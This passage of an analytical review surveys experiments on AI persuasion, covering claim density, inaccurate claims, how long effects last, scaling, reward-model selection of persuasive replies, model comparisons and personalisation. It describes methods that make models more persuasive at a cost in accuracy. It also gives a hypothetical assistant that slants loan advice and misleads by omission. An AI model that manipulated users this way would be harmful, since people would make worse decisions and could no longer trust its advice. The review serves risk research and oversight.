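Other experiments also suggest that models persuade by giving information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models different instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They also outperformed models told to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. In Canada and Poland, chatbots that Lin and colleagues told to avoid facts and evidence were significantly less persuasive.

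Confidence seems a less likely explanation, although Liu and colleagues suggested that AI wins because it expresses more conviction than people do. In the 2026 study, the AI hedged less than the humans but also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for both didn't reduce its lead.

### Would one more claim persuade anyone?

The experiments don't prove that adding a claim to a conversation makes it more persuasive. The researchers randomised who was arguing and under what instructions, but never the number of claims by itself. An instruction to provide information also changes a message's length, structure and tone. In Canada and Poland, the no-facts instruction also forbade the chatbot to use rationality or critical thinking, so the chatbot may have become less persuasive because it lost its reasoning as well as its facts. One referee called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" and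 asked to see what the chatbot had written.

A participant who is curious about a policy asks more questions and so hears more claims, and may already have been more willing to change their mind.

The results also don't fit a fixed value per claim. At 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have lowered the slowed AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. The coached debaters' results are even harder to explain. Coaching raised their count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, to only four or five per conversation, yet the slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Claim density therefore can't fully explain the results. The debaters may have chosen their claims more carefully or had other skills that made up the difference.

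If claims do cause persuasion, there are several possible reasons, which Hackenburg and colleagues list but can't distinguish with their data. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument the person cares about. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. If the second explanation is right, the AI persuades by finding a reason the person accepts. If the third is right, it exploits a mental shortcut, which is much closer to manipulation, and many weak arguments would work nearly as well as many good ones. An experimenter could test these explanations by keeping length and speed constant while randomly varying how many claims a message contains and how relevant they are to the reader.

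### Inaccurate claims

After each conversation, participants in the 2026 study rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard them felt they had learned just as much.

Software did the fact-checking, and its mistakes would weaken any correlation. Participants also gave one rating for a whole conversation, so someone might have noticed a false statistic and still considered their partner honest overall. But if participants had been good at noticing falsehoods, the correlation would probably have been much stronger.

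The inaccurate claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Waldron suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. In the voter experiments, most claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful.

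Counting false claims also misses replies that deceive by leaving out facts, such as the loan reply that omitted the totals. Rand makes the same point about political arguments, which can mislead by omission even when their claims are accurate.

### The donation experiment

People can agree with a policy without giving up any money, so Hackenburg and colleagues ended with a test of charitable giving. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of these canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to the control AI, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

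Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (14.7 percentage points of the bonus). Claude also increased the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did, but most of its advantage came from donors giving more.

The researchers told Claude to concentrate on what an individual donation would achieve, rather than pack the conversation with information, the strategy that had worked for policies. Their earlier work had found that information-packed conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, and that a model's effect on attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. Claude's success shows that AI can change what people do with small sums of money, but it doesn't show that the claim-density explanation extends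 to behaviour. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, but these ratings don't identify the cause of its success, because people who had been convinced may simply have thought well of whoever convinced them.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. By then neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting advantage remains possible.

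### How long the effects last

Opinions also drifted back, and in three experiments that surveyed people again after four to six weeks, a little more than a third of the effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on British participants remained after a month. In the American voter experiment, about 34% remained after 41 days. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, a similar share remained, with the effect falling from 13 points to about 5 in five weeks.

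The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for much longer. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the policy experiments answered the same questions again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable.

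Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but about 14% of the AI's effect remained. The comparison is rough because the long follow-up involved different models and policies from the short ones. Politeness towards the researchers is also an unlikely explanation for a lasting effect, since people would hardly keep it up for ten months.

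Because the effect of a single conversation fades, timing is important. A campaign would get much more from talking to voters in the week before an election than the previous winter. The fading gives people less protection when they act straight away. The participants who gave their bonus to Save the Children didn't get it back when their enthusiasm faded, and if the woman signs for a five-year loan tonight, she will owe the money long after she has forgotten the conversation.

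With daily contact, an assistant's influence only has to last until the next conversation. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each one shifts their view by 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains a month later. Their total shift is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second (4 + 10) and 15.6 after the third. Eventually it alternates between about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. The effect of a single conversation would have almost disappeared by then.

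This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful because people may have already heard the best arguments. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while the human persuaders didn't. They attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and an assistant that is nearly always right might become more persuasive with use. The field experiment in which eight weeks of hidden steering had little effect doesn't settle the question either, because it tested concealed influence, not repeated open argument.

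### Persuaders still untested

The AI's lead comes from text-only conversations, and professional canvassers are used to talking. It isn't obvious that speech would have closed the gap, because earlier research found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. The chat software may have handicapped the humans more. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them using AI-generated text, and persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be much faster.

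The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but all the participants had volunteered for paid online studies, so this tells us little about people who would leave the conversation. The study was also limited to particular kinds of experts. Elite debaters, for example, train to win over judges and may be worse at winning over the person they are arguing with. Hackenburg and colleagues mention salespeople, negotiators and politicians as groups that might do better.

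For an assistant that someone consults every day, the most important gap in these experiments is that every participant was talking to a stranger. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The woman knows both her assistant and the sister who might tell her to take the three-year loan, and none of these experiments compared two persuaders like that.

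## How persuasiveness changes with model size, training and capability

The models that beat champion debaters will soon be outdated, and how persuasive their successors will be depends on what makes a model persuasive. "Scaling", the usual word for making AI models better, can mean three things. It can mean using more computation in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It can mean changing the post-training, which alters how a model talks to people but not its size. It can also mean simply that this year's models are more capable than last year's, usually because of both of these and many other changes.

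If persuasiveness comes mainly from computing power, only a few rich companies and governments will have the most persuasive systems. If it comes mainly from post-training, a small group could turn a free model into a good persuader. If it comes with general capability, every developer's models will become more persuasive as they improve, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

### More computation

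The largest study of these questions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. Hackenburg and colleagues report 42,357 different participants, all UK adults. The headline figure of 76,977 is higher because people were counted again each time they took part. Between December 2024 and May 2025, participants either talked to one of 19 models, which argued for one side of one of 707 political issues, or joined a control group. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

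Researchers count pre-training computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For models whose details are public, the study's figures follow a simple rule:

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), which took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The smallest model in the study has half a billion parameters and took about 5,000 times less computation to train.

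Finished commercial models differ in post-training as well as size, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore gave open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They also tested models with their developers' own post-training.

| Models compared | Gain per tenfold increase in computation | 95% interval |
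|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive when post-training was identical. The developers' own models showed no reliable trend with size, but the interval for the slope is wide enough to just include the 1.83 points found for open models. Most of these developers keep the size of their models secret, so the computation figures are outside estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5 rests on remarks by industry insiders that it took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4. Random errors in such estimates make a real slope look flatter than it is.

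Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show how much post-training can affect persuasiveness. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though outsiders believe the two are the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI was presumably trying to make a better product, and someone who used both versions for recipes and emails would have had no reason to notice the difference in persuasiveness.

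### How far the line might go

On the pooled estimate, a model with ten times the computation of the largest ones in the study would gain 1.59 points on top of an effect of about 10.6, and a model with a hundred times the computation would gain 3.19. To gain another 10 points, a developer would need

10 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 6.3 orders of magnitude

more computation, or about two million times as much. The interval around the slope allows for anything from 50,000 times to 2 billion times. If the largest training runs quadrupled every year, which is only an assumption, two-million-fold growth would take a little over ten years.

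A straight line on this kind of graph already means diminishing returns, because each further 1.59 points requires another tenfold increase in scale. The researchers also tried fitting a flexible curve, but they kept the line because the curve didn't predict results for left-out models significantly better. With only 17 models, each with its own margin of error, a slight curve is still possible.

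The line may be too steep. Someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move only 10 points, and some psychologists think there are hard limits to how far people can be persuaded. Part of the slope may also come from larger models being able to follow a conversation when very small ones can't, an improvement that happens only once. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others gave people a single written message from one of 24 models, up to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and found diminishing returns to model size. The Levers paper suggests that conversation may leave more room for improvement than a single message does.

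The line may also be too shallow. The horizontal axis counts only pre-training computation, so better post-training can make a model more persuasive without moving it along the axis. New designs could also change how persuasive a model is for a given amount of computation. And the line describes nine minutes of political argument with a stranger, so it would hardly be affected by an ability that matters only over months, such as remembering which worries someone has stopped mentioning.

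### Training a model to persuade

In the GPT-4o comparison, post-training affected persuasiveness by accident. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to increase it on purpose, mainly with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. To build it, they trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. The copy learned to read a conversation up to a given point and predict the final change of opinion.

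At every turn of a new conversation, the reward model then scored 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment) and picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection did not train the model that wrote the candidates.

The gain depends on how much the candidate replies differ in persuasiveness and how accurately the reward model ranks them. As an invented example, suppose the candidates would shift someone by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If their effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect reward model would add about 3.3 points. A reward model whose scores correlate at 0.5 with the true effects would add half that, about 1.6 points. Doubling the number of candidates would raise this only to about 1.9 points. Halving the standard deviation would halve the gain.

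For open Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that their developers had already post-trained, the average gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers suspect that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

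The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems, since many small open models run on a laptop. This is partly right, but the system they tested still needed a frontier model, because a version of GPT-4o specially trained as a reward model chose between the small model's replies. It also needed tens of thousands of conversations with real people, which the researchers have withheld for privacy reasons. Another group could collect its own conversations and train a smaller reward model, although that model might not choose as well. On the other hand, the reward model chose only between replies written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect that choosing between replies written under different instructions would work better.

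Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised their persuasiveness by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. A conversation can rank among the most persuasive because the participant was easy to persuade, and in that case copying it teaches a model nothing useful.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Its 835 participants read texts on ten divisive issues, and most of the texts came from versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, in which the model learned from pairs of more and less persuasive arguments for the same claim, added only 0.03.

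This result is hard to interpret because the model had first been trained on conspiracy websites. The researchers did this because the original model kept refusing to write persuasively, even after someone had modified it to refuse less. Some of the 0.30 may come from undoing the damage that the conspiracy texts did to the model's arguments. The researchers also chose their training settings by asking another model whether the output was coherent, which isn't a good way to find the most persuasive settings. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than a neutral text, so the experiment may have been poor at producing persuasion in general. The result is weak evidence against learning from preferences, and it doesn't test the Levers method of choosing between replies during a conversation.

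Cheng and You (2025) report in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, made even small models much better persuaders. They measured this in artificial environments built from records of people persuading each other, so the result doesn't show how much a real listener's opinion would change.

### What a change of instructions is worth

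A developer can also make a model more persuasive by changing its instructions, without further training. In the Levers study, instructions to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a plain request to persuade, and the next-best of the eight sets of instructions added 1.37. Dividing each gain by 1.59 gives its rough equivalent in computation.

| Change | Gain | Equivalent increase in computation |
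|---|---|---|
| Reward model, developers' own models | 0.63 pp | 2.5 times |
| Instructions to use information | 2.29 pp | 28 times |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 pp | 29 times |
| Newer instead of older GPT-4o | 3.50 pp | 160 times |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a paragraph of instructions increases persuasiveness as much as training a model with 28 times the compute. That figure is as uncertain as the estimated slope between compute and persuasiveness, but the ranking of the effects is useful for deciding what to monitor. A regulator who tracked only the size of training runs would miss most of the changes that affected persuasiveness in this study.

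The gains from model, instructions and training are not simply additive. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based only on the combination of these three factors behind each. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

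### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with the information-heavy instructions and 78% with other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model reduced the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one and 12.5 points less accurate.

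Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate, so size doesn't explain the inaccuracy. Models trained to imitate successful conversations became 4.9 points more accurate, though hardly more persuasive, so persuasion training doesn't always make models less truthful.

A model with access to web search did the fact-checking, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But the two results for GPT-4.5 under the same instructions, 56% and 72%, differ by more than most of the effects in question, so comparisons within one experiment, such as between the two versions of GPT-4o, are more reliable than comparisons across experiments.

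False claims might help to persuade people, or they might be a side effect of making so many claims. The researchers tested this by telling a large Llama model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found no link between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The side-effect explanation is more likely, but either way the listener hears more falsehoods. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven false claims per conversation, compared with fewer than one in the average conversation.

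This could limit a persuader that needs to keep someone's trust. The argument about trusted assistants depends on a long record of being right, and an assistant that made seven false claims every time it discussed politics would put that record at risk. Participants in the 2026 contest with human experts were bad at noticing inaccurate claims, which makes the risk smaller. Still, the settings that make an assistant most persuasive in a single conversation may not keep someone's trust over a year.

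### Comparing the frontier models

The newest models in the Levers study were from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 Americans. The first experiment, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. The models argued about raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges.

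Unlike in the Levers study, the researchers here counted the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, so an effect of 20 points means that 20 more people in a hundred took that side.

In August, the chatbots raised support for the college policy by 20.3 points and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The same three researchers had worked on the 2025 study that found a Claude model no more persuasive than such advertisements. The chatbots' lead is therefore some evidence of progress, since the human side of the comparison had hardly changed. (A fault left the minimum-wage video blank, so for that issue they had to borrow a figure from the earlier study.)

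In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. Claude's estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, mostly because results varied between issues and sides of the argument. The differences are clearer within a single issue, such as the minimum wage, where Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7, each with a margin of error of less than 3.

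The ranking also depends on the instructions. Half of the chatbots received a plain request to persuade, and the other half received the information-heavy instructions from the Levers study.

| Model, November 2025 | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 outperformed Claude with plain instructions, but Claude ranks first when the results for both kinds of instructions are averaged. The drop for GPT-5 is probably not due to chance, because GPT-4.1 had also fallen, from 17.1 to 12.7, in the August experiment. Instructions that help one company's model can evidently hurt another's, so a safety test that uses only one set may badly underestimate what a model can do.

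Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers didn't produce more attitude change. This fits poorly with the idea that claim density drives persuasion, although a rating for citing evidence isn't the same as a count of claims, and many Americans may already have heard the main facts about the minimum wage. Urging people to act, for instance by calling their state representative, had the strongest link with attitude change, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under plain instructions. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative when someone has already changed their mind, so the attitude change may have led to the suggestion.

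### Do newer models persuade better?

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability are substantially increasing persuasiveness. Their two experiments can't establish this directly, because the November one used different participants and had models argue both sides of each issue. But Grok 4 was tested in both, so it provides a rough baseline. With the newer models, Claude's lead over Grok on the minimum wage grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9, and GPT went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. Chance could explain these changes, because each has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points. That is well above the changes for Claude and Gemini and about as large as the one for GPT. The Gemini comparison may also reflect model size, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of Google's smaller, cheaper models.

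Tadepalli sees a clear trajectory in the wider literature, from models that matched ordinary people to models that beat experts. But those studies also differed in format, topics and human opponents. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between families of models across older experiments, but they had only three to five results for each family. The trend is probably real, but nobody has measured well how steep it is. Researchers would need to test old and new models in the same experiment with the same instructions to measure this.

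Persuasiveness has not kept pace with other abilities. According to figures that Chen and colleagues cite, the best score on a test of research-level mathematics rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025. Unlike solving a fixed mathematics problem, which depends only on the model, persuading someone also depends on the listener, who has other things to do and may already have heard the argument.

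Hackenburg and colleagues list GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 among the newest models in the contest with human experts. The conversations ended in May 2026, so the results don't cover models released since the summer.

### Why the risk can grow when the effect doesn't

An experiment measures how much one conversation persuades one person. The harm to a population also depends on how many people talk to the system (exposure), whether they act on its advice (reliance), how often it tries to steer them (propensity), whether the effect lasts until they decide (persistence), and whether they can catch a bad answer by checking. Greater capability can change most of these factors without making any single conversation more persuasive.

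This version of the car-loan example uses invented numbers. The assistant becomes more useful from the first year to the second, but its slanted answers don't become more persuasive.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask an assistant about a car loan | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share who would act on its answer | 20% | 40% |
| Share of answers slanted towards the worse loan | 1% | 1% |
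| Share of people whose choice a slanted answer changes | 10% | 10% |
| Share for whom the change lasts until they sign | 50% | 50% |
| Share who don't catch the problem by checking | 50% | 75% |
| People who end up with the worse loan | 50 | 450 |

The harm grows ninefold, although an efficacy test would give the same result in both years. Harm can also fall even as persuasiveness rises. If the second-year assistant were twice as persuasive but the developer cut slanted answers from 1% to 0.1%, only 90 people would end up with the worse loan.

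Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are unrelated, which they probably aren't. The people who rely most on an assistant may be the least likely to check its answers. If nobody who acted on the answers checked them, the figure for the first year would be 100 instead of 50.

Exposure to election information from AI is already considerable but hard to measure. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, cites surveys that put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at 8% to 40%, depending on the question. 65% say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search engines, which people read without having decided to consult an AI.

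People will probably rely more on assistants as models improve, because ignoring one that is usually right would often lead to worse decisions. Better models may also give advice that is harder to check. A user can add up two sets of loan payments herself, but if the assistant compares the tax treatment of six pensions, she may have no practical way to tell whether it left one out.

A model's propensity to persuade follows capability much less closely, since it depends on training and instructions. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers when the Princeton researchers asked it voting questions through users' own accounts. But when Chen and colleagues told models to argue for a policy, the models refused only once in the November experiment and never in the August one.

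The effect of a persuasion attempt depends heavily on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden steering shifted them by 0.034. This tenfold difference is much larger than the one in the Levers study, where the best combination of model, training and instructions was only 1.7 times as persuasive as the average. Multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of ChatGPT users would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger from hidden political steering.

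Developers mostly monitor what their models can do. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, to track models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways. It has tested Gemini 3 Pro for this capability. Such a test can help detect a sudden increase in a model's capability. It would not detect the change between the two years in the loan example, because the model's persuasive ability stays the same while its users come to depend on it.

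## Whether knowing the user makes a model more persuasive

In the Levers study, the largest experiment on AI persuasion, models were only slightly more persuasive when they had information about the participant. The argument about trusted assistants, however, depends on the assumption that an assistant persuades people more easily when it knows them well.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using this information:

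- They added it to the model's instructions. The model saw the participant's opening score on the issue, from 0 to 100, and the participant's own written explanation of it.
- They trained models on successful earlier conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the score and explanation, plus nine facts such as age, education, party, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to the person.
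- They gave the same information to the reward model, which chose between candidate replies.

Each time, the comparison was with a similar system that lacked the information. The supplement to the study gives separate estimates, including these:

| Use of personal information | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| In the instructions (GPT-4o) | 0.62 pp | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| In training (open models) | 0.02 pp | −0.81 to 0.85 |
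| In the reward model (open models) | 0.89 pp | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| In training and the reward model (open models) | 0.94 pp | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| All methods and experiments pooled | 0.43 pp | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The models' persuasive effect was 8.5 points without personal information, and personalisation increased it by about 5%. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added more than five times as much as personalisation did. No estimate of personalisation's effect exceeded 1 point, although some intervals extend well beyond that. Personal information may have increased persuasion more when used through the reward model than through training, but chance could explain the difference.

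These figures measure the value of knowing about the participant in advance, because a model that started with no information could still learn about them during the conversation. Two of the study's sets of instructions told models to adapt to the listener as they talked, and both did worse than a plain request to persuade. Drawing out people's views before arguing lowered the effect by 1.53 points, and appealing to their moral values lowered it by 0.78. In the last experiment, models with these instructions made about two factual claims per conversation, compared with 22 for models told to use information. An assistant that remembers its user could start arguing without first asking questions.

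### The GPT-4 debates

One well-known experiment seemed to show that personal information makes a model much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use this information "astutely". Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

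The researchers compared each other type of opponent with a human who had no personal information about the participant. When the opponent was GPT-4 with personal information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher. The odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 without that information and 15.7% lower with a human who had it, but either of these two differences could be due to chance.

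The 81.2% combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of GPT-4's knowing the six facts. To isolate the second, we have to compare the two versions of GPT-4:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The six facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) gives P = 0.07 and an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, and says that the comparison can't establish a benefit from personalisation. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. The interval includes no benefit, a benefit as small as the one in the Levers study, and an increase that more than doubles the odds, so the two experiments don't really conflict.

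Personal information may also matter more in these debates because GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, whereas models in the Levers study could make many points. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between the informed and uninformed versions, and suspect that the informed one raised different issues. The choice of issue matters more when a debater has room for only one.

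### When knowing the listener should help

Suppose there are two arguments for a rail subsidy, one about fares and one about clean air. Half the population moves 12 points on hearing about fares and 6 on hearing about air, and for the other half it is the other way round. These numbers are invented. A persuader who can make only one argument and knows nothing about the listener achieves an average of 9 points. One who always knows which argument suits the listener achieves 12. One who guesses correctly 57% of the time achieves

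(0.57 × 12) + (0.43 × 6) = 9.42,

a gain of about the size that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

Such a small gain could have at least three explanations. The persuader may be bad at guessing which argument suits whom, as in the calculation. People may mostly respond to the same arguments, so even perfect knowledge of the listener would add little. Or the persuader may have time to make both arguments, in which case it can reach almost 12 points without knowing anything about the listener, provided the weaker argument doesn't put the listener off. Months of stored conversations would help the persuader guess better, but wouldn't help much in the other two cases.

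An earlier experiment used single messages, which leave less room to cover everything. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when the model tailored them to the reader's demographic details and politics. The number and type of details made no difference. They suggest that the best case for a policy may be one that appeals to most people, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with critics that one model and one style of prompting can't show that personalisation doesn't work, and say that the result may be a lower bound.

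Models may also be poor at using what they know about a user. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on tasks where it helps to work out what the listener believes and wants. When the task was to persuade real people, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and human persuaders 45%. But in an earlier version, where a persuader had to disclose particular information to succeed, o3 did no better than chance when it wasn't told what the listener believed and wanted. The paper suggests that o3 may have persuaded real people with familiar arguments about the topic rather than points chosen for them. If so, a model that is better at reading people might gain more from the same information.

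### Messages matched to personality

Results are more favourable to personalisation when the model is given information about the reader's psychology. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's personality traits or political ideology, for uses including marketing, political appeals and health advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the matched messages had significantly more influence than generic ones on how persuasive people found them and on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of their debate paper, reports that another team had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to suit the reader's personality and found them slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

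A reader's opinion of a message is weak evidence that it changed the reader's beliefs. Someone who likes adventure may call an advertisement about adventure persuasive because they enjoyed it, without wanting the product any more than before. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to bodily signals, describes experiments in which a chatbot asked for charitable donations using more or less emotional language, or different personalities. These differences affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. Willingness to pay is better evidence of persuasion than a rating, but weaker evidence than a purchase.

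| Study | What the model knew | Compared with | Outcome | Result of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons for it, up to nine other facts | Uninformed AI | Opinion, 0 to 100 | +0.43 pp |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Untargeted AI message | Opinion | No advantage found |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Uninformed human (headline) or uninformed AI | Agreement, 1 to 5 | +49% odds against uninformed AI, not significant |
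| Matz and colleagues | Personality or ideology | Generic AI message | Perceived persuasiveness, willingness to pay or donate | Significant advantage |

Overall, I think these studies suggest that models become slightly more persuasive when given the sort of personal information a campaign could buy or collect in a survey. The Levers estimate deserves the most weight because it is by far the most precise, and because its models knew the participant's own reasons for disagreeing, which seem more useful in an argument than age or ethnicity. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly implemented personalisation, so the older literature adds little evidence.

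### From a short profile to months of conversation

An assistant's memory can contain details that a demographic profile lacks. With only her age, education, job and politics, the assistant of the woman with the car loan might guess that she worries about money, as most people borrowing £6,000 do. Besides her irregular hours and the evening in March, her stored conversations would show that she tends to take her sister's advice, and that she changed energy supplier when the assistant showed her a table of costs. They would also show which evidence she accepts and when she is tired or upset.

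*Tailored to you* comes closest to testing this kind of memory. 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the model received summaries of the person's earlier sessions. For another, it received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and personality. For a control group, it started afresh each day.

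Both personalised groups felt much better known by the model than the control group did, but they were no readier to take its advice. After the first session, both reported taking up less advice than the control group. Memory can't explain this in the memory group, because the model had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues think the instructions to personalise may have caused it. The later sessions are a better test of memory, because the summaries had accumulated by then. All the groups became more receptive to advice over the five days, but the memory group's receptiveness rose no faster than the control group's (a difference of 0.02 points per session, which could easily be chance).

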